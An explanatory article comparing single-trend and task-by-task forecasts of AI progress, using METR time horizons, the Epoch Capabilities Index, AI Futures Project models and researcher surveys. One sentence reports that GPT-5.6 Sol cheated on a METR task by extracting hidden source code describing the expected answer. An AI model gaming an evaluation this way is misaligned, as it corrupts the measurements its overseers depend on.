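# Forecasting AI progress task by task or from a single trend: information work, physical work and the dates of particular risks

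## Two ways to forecast when AI will be able to do something

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence systems will reach a given level of ability or use, and how likely each date is. An *aggregate forecast* fits a trend to one overall measure of AI capability and extends it to that level. A *task-by-task forecast* breaks the level down into kinds of task, estimates each kind separately and then combines the estimates. The two methods can give dates decades apart, largely because general-purpose robots have so far improved more slowly than software.

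*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate about how soon AI could become self-sufficient. It is between Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes for the publication Understanding AI. *Self-sufficient AI* means AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand themselves without any human labour, which includes running chip factories and the mines and power plants that supply them. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty.

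An aggregate forecaster might start from the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) lists METR's figures as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by early 2026. That is a 1,440-fold rise in roughly four years, or one doubling every four and a half months. The forecaster then has to decide what length of task is comparable to running a factory. If it is a working month for a skilled person (about 167 hours), the trend reaches it around the middle of 2027. If it is a working year (2,000 hours), the date is about the end of 2028. However, METR's tasks are software tasks, while running a factory also involves physical work such as replacing a seized pump.

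A task-by-task forecaster starts by listing the tasks that people in the factory still do. Lee guesses that machines already handle most of the routine work and that people stay on because equipment breaks, someone has to cover the night shift, and someone has to know which settings a particular machine needs. He admits that he does not know the industry well, and Cotra wishes someone would map how automated the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is today, so neither has the task list they need. Even a crude list changes the answer. Suppose AI could diagnose every fault from the machines' logs by 2029, but robots could not carry out the repairs until 2040 (these dates are invented). The factory would then need people until 2040, however good the software is.

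### Tasks and milestones

A *task* is a single piece of work with a result that someone can check, such as ordering a part or fitting it. A *milestone* is the stated level of AI capability or deployment whose date the forecaster wants to predict, and reaching it usually requires many tasks. An *information-intensive task* has inputs and outputs that can all pass through a computer. A *physical task* requires moving, handling or sensing things in the world. A *mixed task* has both an information part and a physical part. For example, an engineer might work out from sensor readings why an etching machine is failing, then open it up and change a valve. Forecasters can often split a mixed task into its two parts, in this case at the point where the engineer picks up the tools.

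Most jobs include some information work, which *Working with AI* (2025), a study of 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, describes as creating, processing and communicating information. Far fewer jobs consist entirely of it. The research institute Epoch AI assessed which tasks in a US government database of occupations a person could do from home with a computer and an internet connection. About 34% of tasks qualified, but all five of the most important tasks qualified in only about 13% of occupations. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because an AI model labelled the tasks and a person checked only a small sample, and because economists studying the pandemic had earlier estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. The broad pattern is more credible, and it suggests that AI able to do every information-intensive task would still leave some physical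 work for people in most workplaces.

### Doing it once, doing it reliably, and wide use

People who disagree about when AI will do a job are often talking about different dates. The date of *capability* is when a system first completes the task under favourable conditions. The date of *reliability* is when it does so dependably and at a price someone would pay. The date of *use* is when the technology is widespread. A chip factory that ran for one demonstration shift with nobody inside would meet the standard of capability, but this would be little evidence that the owner could run it permanently without staff.

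In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between capability and reliability. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on simulated airline customer service and on general assistant work such as browsing the web and handling files. Each model attempted each task five times. Accuracy rose over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and barely any in assistant work. The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow base, but the gap appeared in models from all three companies tested.

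One of their measures shows why an average success rate is not enough. If a system succeeds at a given task with probability *p*, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 when the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when the outcome is a coin flip. A 50% time horizon does not distinguish between two systems that both succeed 50% of the time overall, but their consistency can differ. Suppose one solves the same half of the tasks on every attempt. Its consistency is 1, and a manager can safely hand it that half. If the other solves each task on half of its attempts, its consistency is 0 and the manager cannot trust it to do any of them unsupervised.

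How much this matters depends on whether a person checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. In a factory without people, nobody would check the work. Lee recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that it proved very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%, or one failure in 10,000 cases instead of one in 100.

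Cost also affects whether a capable machine gets used. Lee describes a robot prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. Such a machine might pass every test of capability, but no factory would buy it. Epoch AI's evidence about robots in 2026 suggests that they can now perform some harder tasks, but not yet reliably enough for widespread commercial deployment. Robots in commercial service do simpler things, such as warehouse picking and delivery.

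A technology that works still takes time to spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method, building products on it and the diffusion of those products, and stresses the large gap between models and products. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives rough estimates of the delay in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. His rule of thumb is that software takes twenty years or more to reach mass adoption, hardware takes longer, and a technology takes over fifty years to reshape the economy. He recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich, and his own first ride in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. In 2026 Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars.

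Brooks picked those cases himself, and when a reader suggested that the cycles might be getting shorter, he called this the mistake of believing that this time is different. AI coding assistants fit his scheme badly. As Rabanser and colleagues note, they reached wide adoption while still making errors, because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect. So when someone is there to catch the failures, a tool can be widely used before it is reliable enough to work unsupervised. Robots, unlike software, have to be built one by one, and Epoch AI has analyzed how fast their production could grow. Building enough robots for a single chip factory may be a minor matter, but for robots throughout the economy, Lee allows ten to twenty years between a working prototype and the 100 million or billion machines he has in mind.

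### Reading a probabilistic forecast

A careful forecast is a probability distribution, which divides 100% among the possible dates, including "never". Its *median* is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Lee, for example, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at under 10%, the median at fifty years, and the chance that it never comes at 10 or 20%.

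News reports tend to give only the median of a forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the expert panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance gives unconditional chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions. The forecast defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The 2050 date therefore doesn't apply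 to physical work such as repairs in a chip factory.

A median also hides how far the forecasters disagree with each other. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed a 2023 survey of AI researchers about when it would become feasible to automate all tasks or occupations. The median year in his combined estimate is 2073, but a quarter of the experts put the chance of automation by 2048 at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more. Their answers predate most of the recent growth in time horizons, so the dates are outdated, but his advice on presenting forecasts still applies. He recommends giving at least two points on the distribution (here 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103) and, wherever possible, the spread of individual opinion.

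Even the form of the question shifts the median. Some of the survey's respondents were asked how many years it would be until machines had a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median answer was 20 years. Others were asked for the probability within a fixed number of years, and their median answer reached 50% only at 40 years.

*Broad Timelines*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that when such disagreement persists among informed people, a forecaster should adopt a broad distribution, because a narrow one assumes that many equally able people see things less clearly than the forecaster does. This is sensible advice about how wide a forecast should be, but it doesn't settle where the middle should be, which depends on the method.

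### Where the two methods part

The aggregate forecast is simple and easy to test. In the same survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8 METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so forecasters could see within weeks that their predictions were probably too low. Robotics had no comparable measure when Erdil (2025) complained in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that the field lacked high-quality benchmarks for both robots and remote work.

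However, a trend may hold only for the tasks used to measure it. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, proposed a single scale for all cognitive work: a system is a "one-hour AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have an hour. He roughly guessed that this time limit would grow tenfold every year and a half. METR's figures since then give a similar rate, tenfold every 1.3 years, but the starting levels differ. Ngo placed the systems of 2023 at one second and approaching one minute, while METR's figure for GPT-4 in the same year was four minutes. The figures differ because Ngo required success across most kinds of cognitive task and METR used a particular set of tasks. At the recent pace, the difference in starting level alone shifts a forecast by between nine months and three years.

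One reader of Ngo's post objected that tasks of equal length can differ in kind, arguing that a month spent summarising an enormous book is nothing like a month spent designing a new type of lidar, the laser sensor used in many self-driving cars. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all month-long tasks at once, but expected it to do so over a shorter period than people would otherwise guess. He treated manual labour separately, predicting that people would still do it better than AI-controlled robots at the end of 2025.

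Separate estimates can capture such differences. Epoch AI discusses an old example, Moravec's paradox, which is the observation that formal reasoning is easier to automate than perception and movement. But separate estimates require more assumptions, and errors in those assumptions compound. Erdil criticizes an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu of how much AI would add to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu's inputs were that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that automating 23% of those would be profitable, and that doing so would cut their cost by about 15%. Multiplying the three gives a gain of about 0.7%. Doubling each input raises the gain to 5.5%, eight times as much.

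Erdil objects that all these inputs describe current AI, so a forecaster can list tasks carefully and still miss abilities that do not exist yet. He would extrapolate trends for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level, and judge the rest by how much data, computing power and algorithmic progress they would need. A forecaster who followed this advice would use both methods.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether one cause drives progress everywhere. Cotra expects AI systems to learn physical tasks the way they learned coding, conversation and essay writing, which they picked up at around the same time through training on very broad data. She suspects that robots are limited more by their "brains" than by their bodies. If she is right, a trend in general capability also helps forecast what robots will be able to do. Lee sees hands, energy use and repair costs as separate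 obstacles. Six years ago, it seemed to him that the company Starship's sidewalk delivery robots would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though he cannot think of any major breakthrough they needed.

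## Extrapolating a single trend

To make an aggregate forecast, a forecaster picks a measure of capability, decides which past models to include, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the measure over time. The forecast is the date when the line crosses a threshold chosen to represent the milestone. A straight line on a log scale means exponential growth, with a constant doubling time determined by the slope. If the measure is *h*₀ today and doubles every *D* days, it reaches a threshold *H* after *D* × log₂(*H*/*h*₀) days. People who accept the same measure can still disagree by years, because *D* depends on which past models they include and *H* depends on which milestone they choose.

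### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks that take people from one second to 30 hours. One 3-second task is to pick out a particular type of file by its name, and one 8-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. For most tasks, they timed skilled professionals and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and software marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

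Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and the researchers fitted a curve to that decline for each model:

*p* = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. For example, a hypothetical model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 has a 64% chance of success on a one-hour task, 36% on a four-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. This gap is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones.

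A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI system can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains this distinction and notes that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Many short tasks also don't count as one long task, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still have a difficulty of one hour.

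The last step is to regress the logarithm of each model's horizon on its release date. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240) for models released from 2019 to early 2025. They trust this slope more than the horizon of any single model. If the two-hour tasks in the suite are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope barely changes.

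### How the Epoch Capabilities Index merges benchmarks

METR's method depends on knowing how long its tasks take people, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines scores that models have already obtained on many separate benchmarks. ECI's statistical model resembles METR's curve. Each AI model gets one ability number *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope α, so that the predicted score is σ(α × (*C* − *D*)). A fitting program then looks for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best reproduce all the known scores. ECI can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, provided that other models' scores link their benchmarks together.

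METR bases difficulty on how long the work takes humans, while the ECI infers it from how well AI models did. Points on the index therefore have no meaning outside it, so a forecaster can't tell from a score of 180, say, what work a system could do.

Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the top overall score of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra also holds the record on a separate maths index, at 170, but on the software engineering index it scores 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Someone forecasting automated coding has good reason to prefer the software engineering index to the overall one.

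Forecasters convert points to hours by comparing the two measures on models that have both. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, a horizon that doubles every four months corresponds to a rise of 15 points a year. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's in-house version of the index similarly to estimate that the most powerful models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This method can estimate horizons above the upper limit of METR's tasks, but only if the relation between points and hours stays the same above that limit.

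### The fitting window and the date

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work. They chose it partly because new employees take about a month to learn enough about a company to be useful, so an AI system with that horizon might pick up context as a new employee does. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. Going from 12 to 167 hours takes log₂(167/12), or 3.8 doublings.

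How long that takes depends on which models are included in the fit. When METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, it reported three doubling times, which give the dates below. The last column gives the dates for a working year of 2,000 hours, which is 7.4 doublings away.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |
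| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | early January 2027 | November 2027 |

The long window has more data, but the short one reflects how companies build models now. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in a trend fitted only to models from 2024 onwards, because it was based on seven models. The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Switching to the larger suite reduced the estimate since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because the older models' measured horizons became shorter and the newer models' became longer.

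There is reason to expect the pace to change again. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that growth has recently been about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts, and that the boost from these increases will fade once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable part of their computing.

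Evidence from Anthropic suggests the opposite. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that the company's models have gained points on its in-house index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

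The starting point is also uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it reaches one month in June 2026 starting from 66 hours, or in May 2027 starting from 5 hours. If it doubles every 196 days, the range is October 2026 to October 2028. Horizons at a stricter 80% success rate are four to six times shorter, so reaching 80% success on month-long tasks takes another 2 to 2.6 doublings, which is six to eight months on the fast trend and 13 to 17 on the slow one.

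All of these dates assume that growth stays exponential. METR defends this assumption by pointing out that an exponential fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, as METR says, so the fit is poor evidence about when a slowdown might come.

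### From a coding horizon to automated coding

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, wants to date a more consequential milestone than a month-long horizon: the arrival of an *automated coder*. This is an AI system good enough that a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. To date it from the time-horizon trend, the group has to assume how long a horizon such a system would need.

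Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, worked through an earlier version for a stricter milestone, a *superhuman coder*. Such a system could do any coding task that its company's best engineer can do, 30 times faster, and the company could afford to run 30 copies for each human research engineer. They started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of four and a half months. They then added about four months to make the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models internally than they release.

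Jurkovic's median threshold was a month and a half of work. Lifland thought a horizon of six months on real work would be enough, but that this was equivalent to ten years on METR's tasks, given how METR times people. His 80% interval for the ten-year figure ran from one month to 1,200 years.

How much the difference between the two thresholds matters depends on the shape of the curve. With a constant doubling time, and leaving aside the smaller adjustments, the trend reaches Jurkovic's threshold after 10 doublings, in December 2028, and Lifland's after 16.3, in April 2031. But both forecasters gave a probability of 40% or more to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Under that assumption the dates are August 2027 and April 2028, only eight months apart. The doublings then take 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … months, which never adds up to more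 than 45 months, so the trend would reach any threshold, even a horizon of a million years, by December 2028.

The case for this assumption is that someone who can manage a one-month project probably needs to learn little more to manage a two-month one, whereas going from one hour to two may take new skills. Lifland and Jurkovic admit it's unclear whether this is true of AI, which has so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. They later added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement. A month after publication, Lifland revised the model, and his median moved from 2027 to 2029.

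The group's April 2026 forecasts show how much the threshold still matters. Daniel Kokotajlo's model gave a median of June 2028 for the automated coder. In a reply to readers of the AI Futures Project, his colleague Lifland compared Kokotajlo's settings with his own. Replacing Kokotajlo's doubling time of 4 months with Lifland's 4.5 moves the date to October 2028. Also raising the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from Kokotajlo's one year to Lifland's 125 years moves the date to December 2029.

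A 125-fold increase is about seven doublings, which would take 31 months at a constant 4.5 months each. In the model it takes only 14 months, so the doublings must speed up. Lifland thinks he and Kokotajlo disagree about the threshold because Kokotajlo expects a lower success rate to be enough and counts the relevant tasks as shorter, partly because of how Kokotajlo treats work that many people do in parallel. METR's data can't settle either point.

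### What METR's tasks leave out

METR acknowledges that its measure draws mostly on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

The people whose completion times set the task lengths also knew little about the projects. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own coding issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix them than the staff who maintained the code, and AI performance matched the contractors' times. If the same ratio applied to a 12-hour task, a person who knew the code would finish it in about 40 minutes to two and a half hours.

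The tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR itself acknowledges: software can score every answer, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues found that models do worse on messier tasks of the same length, but that performance on the messier half of their suite improved at a similar rate, with no sign of a plateau. This suggests that the trend is relevant to real software work, although performance there lags behind it. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. However, software could score even the messier tasks.

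Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's larger suite take a person eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. In early 2026 METR described even this suite as nearly saturated. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A forecast of a 167-hour horizon is therefore about ten times that limit.

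As the suite runs out of hard tasks, analysts' small decisions affect the results more. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In June, METR found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software.

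*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, came out on November 20, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

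Data from inside AI companies roughly show the gap between the benchmark and real work. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting for flawed tasks and tools, and about nine minutes long at Google. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons are 33 and 41 times longer. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, or about five doublings, real work would trail the benchmark by 15 months on the fast trend and 2.7 years on the slow one. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies.

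OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks more favourable to the trend at lower success rates. By the company's own estimates, its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents thus did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, which implies that their horizon at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. Estimated success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

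### Erdil's case for a longer forecast

Erdil's more basic objection is that extrapolating from current AI misses abilities that don't exist yet. One of his examples is a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which omits programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions. Extrapolating in 2016 would have made a forecaster too pessimistic. But the same objection applies to extending a coding trend to jobs that are nothing like coding, and there it led Erdil to forecast a much later date. In 2025 his median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, with around a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

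He reached this partly by extrapolating a different trend. No benchmark covers remote work as a whole, so he measured AI's economic importance by the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on. His threshold was the total wages paid worldwide for work that people can do remotely, which he estimated at roughly $20 trillion a year. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially at a steady rate, it would reach that threshold in seven or eight years.

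Erdil expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. In his preferred forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 1/0.7 times as long as the one before, seven doublings take 26 years, compared with seven years at a constant rate.

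Erdil bases this expectation on the argument from difficulty. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he estimates that their advantage is about a thousandfold in translation and less than tenfold in tasks that require planning and acting, such as online research. He attributes this to Moravec's paradox, and expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that human brains do efficiently. Automating all remote work would then need about as much computing power as the brains of the people who do it now, and he thinks the world might have that in about 20 years. He also doubts that AI can greatly speed up its own development through better software alone, because researchers need computing power to run experiments, not just ideas. The AI Futures Project's dates depend much more on such a speed-up than his do.

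The usual reply is that trends have predicted AI progress better than arguments about difficulty. Erdil largely concedes this for tasks that AI can already partly do. His examples include a prediction from 2013 that computers would do best at problems whose rules a programmer could write down in advance. He treats this as a failure of extrapolation, but it was also a mistaken judgement about which tasks are hard. METR's original trend, by contrast, underestimated progress. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about two hours in April 2025. At the trend's doubling time of 207 days, horizons would have reached about five hours by February 2026, but METR's central estimate for that month was 12 hours.

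However, that record comes from software tasks that a program can score, so it is much weaker evidence about remote work in general. A forecaster can allow for harder work by assuming that it lags behind software. If AI's horizon in the hardest remote jobs were 100 times shorter, it would reach a month 6.6 doublings later, or between a year and a half and three and a half years. But a fixed lag can't produce a date like Erdil's. Even at 196 days per doubling, moving the month-long horizon from 2028 to 2045 would take more than 30 extra doublings, a gap of over a billionfold. His date would require horizons to grow more slowly, or some other obstacle, such as limited computing power, that longer horizons don't remove.

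## Choosing a milestone and listing the tasks it requires

Erdil's date applies only to work that people can do remotely. A milestone that includes all work should come later, but how much later depends heavily on how the question describes it. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, asks some of them when machines will be able to do every task and others when machines will be able to do every occupation. In the 2023 survey, the median dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the two should be close because occupations consist of tasks.

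### Every task or every occupation

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and asked about two milestones. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) arrives when machines can, without help, do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Full automation of labour* (FAOL) arrives when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do any job to a higher standard and at a lower cost than human workers. For both questions, Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Read literally, both definitions include physical work, though neither mentions it.

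AI Impacts assigned people to the two questions at random. Half of each group named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave probabilities for three fixed periods. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski lists the results:

| Chance of arrival | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 20 years |
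| 50% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 733 years |

The year 2843 deserves no weight because it mostly reflects a minority who expect FAOL extremely late. But the gap between HLMI and FAOL also appears in the raw answers, so the curve fitting did not create it. Among people who named a year for a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. The 15th percentile answers were 7 and 20 years, and the 85th percentile answers were 50 and 200. So both optimists and sceptics put FAOL about three to four times as far away as HLMI.

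Opinion about FAOL is also polarised. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 from respondents' curves and found one large cluster near zero and another near certainty. The median date falls between these two groups and reflects the views of few people in either.

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives the new medians as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. The researchers emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake. The researchers think the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. AI Impacts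 also ran the survey when METR's time horizons were still around 40 minutes, so the answers are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL medians shrank from 105 years in the 2022 survey to 56 in the 2024 survey. The HLMI median moved from 2059 to 2042 and the FAOL median from 2164 to 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers still don't know why the gap is so large.

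### Is the gap a robotics lag?

One possible explanation is that respondents think of a "task" as something done at a desk, and of an "occupation" as a whole job, including the parts that need hands. The HLMI date would then be a forecast for information-intensive tasks, and the gap would be the *robotics lag*, the time between AI mastering the information-intensive tasks that a milestone needs and robots mastering the physical ones. If so, the survey would be very useful for a task-by-task forecast, and it would show that AI researchers expect a lag of more than half a century.

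The answers about individual jobs count against this. Before the FAOL question, respondents gave dates for four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers later than the other group expected HLMI, even though machines that could do every task could also do AI research. Nearly all AI research happens on a computer, so respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks even when robots hardly mattered.

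The order of the questions may explain some of this. People in the HLMI group first saw a selection of narrower tasks, which in the 2023 survey included building a payment website and writing a convincing pop song. They may have taken "every task" to mean more things of that kind, while people who had just thought about surgeons may have had something harder in mind. Other changes of wording also matter, but less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, puts such framing effects at 10 to 15 years for a single definition. An effect of that size would explain only about a quarter of the present gap.

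Some respondents may have answered about adoption despite the instruction not to. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which contradicts the survey's wording. Language models drafted most of their report, and people checked it. If the error got past those checks, a busy researcher filling in a questionnaire could make it too. The instructions also differ, because only the HLMI question asks people to assume that science continues without major disruption. But this could produce a gap of 56 years only if a great many respondents expected a disaster that holds science back for decades.

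Respondents probably don't weigh the definitions closely enough for the gap to be a considered judgement about robots. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers that used an easier milestone, machines collectively able to do almost all economically relevant tasks, and the median date was 2060. AI Impacts' medians for every task were 2061 in 2016 and 2059 in 2022, so the easier milestone seems to have made no difference.

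How quickly the gap shrank is another reason for doubt. The main AI news between 2022 and 2024 was about chatbots, yet the supposed robotics lag fell by 49 years. Someone who shares Cotra's view that better AI "brains" will also advance robotics could defend that change, but it looks more like people giving unstable answers to a question they find hard.

Some respondents surely expect a long lag, as Lee does, but these surveys can't show how many do or how long a lag they expect. Each person answered only one of the two questions, and nobody gave separate dates for the last information-intensive task and the last physical one. So neither 56 nor 69 years is a usable estimate of the robotics lag.

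Adamczewski's solution, published by AI Impacts, is to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pool the answers. More people had answered the HLMI question, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give both equal weight. The combined median is 2073. He worried that readers would otherwise choose whichever date they liked, and his check of 20 publications that cite the 2023 survey supports this concern. Seven reported at least one of the two results, and six of those gave only the HLMI result, which is the earlier date.

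Pooling the forecasts makes sense if the gap comes from the wording, because the errors may partly cancel. But if even some respondents took "task" to mean mental work, the pooled date mixes forecasts of two different milestones. A task-by-task forecaster is better off specifying which physical tasks the milestone includes.

### Metaculus and the model car

Two questions on the forecasting website Metaculus do this, at least in part. In late July 2026, its forecasters' median date was August 2028 for the first "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first "general AI system", the only one of the two that requires a robot.

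A weakly general AI has to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation. It also has to work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the maths section of the SAT (a US college entrance exam), and learn to explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. All of these tasks can be done on a computer, but the first general AI system has to be able to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware. The standard in the question is a 1:8 scale model Ferrari.

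The four-year difference may not reflect a lag in robotics, because the later milestone is also harder in other ways. Its Turing test lasts two hours, and the judges try to expose the machine and can send it images and audio. The same system must also average 90% on a broad academic exam, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. If forecasters expected a robot to build the car in 2029 and a machine to pass the long Turing test in 2032, the gap would be the same, but robotics would not be the cause.

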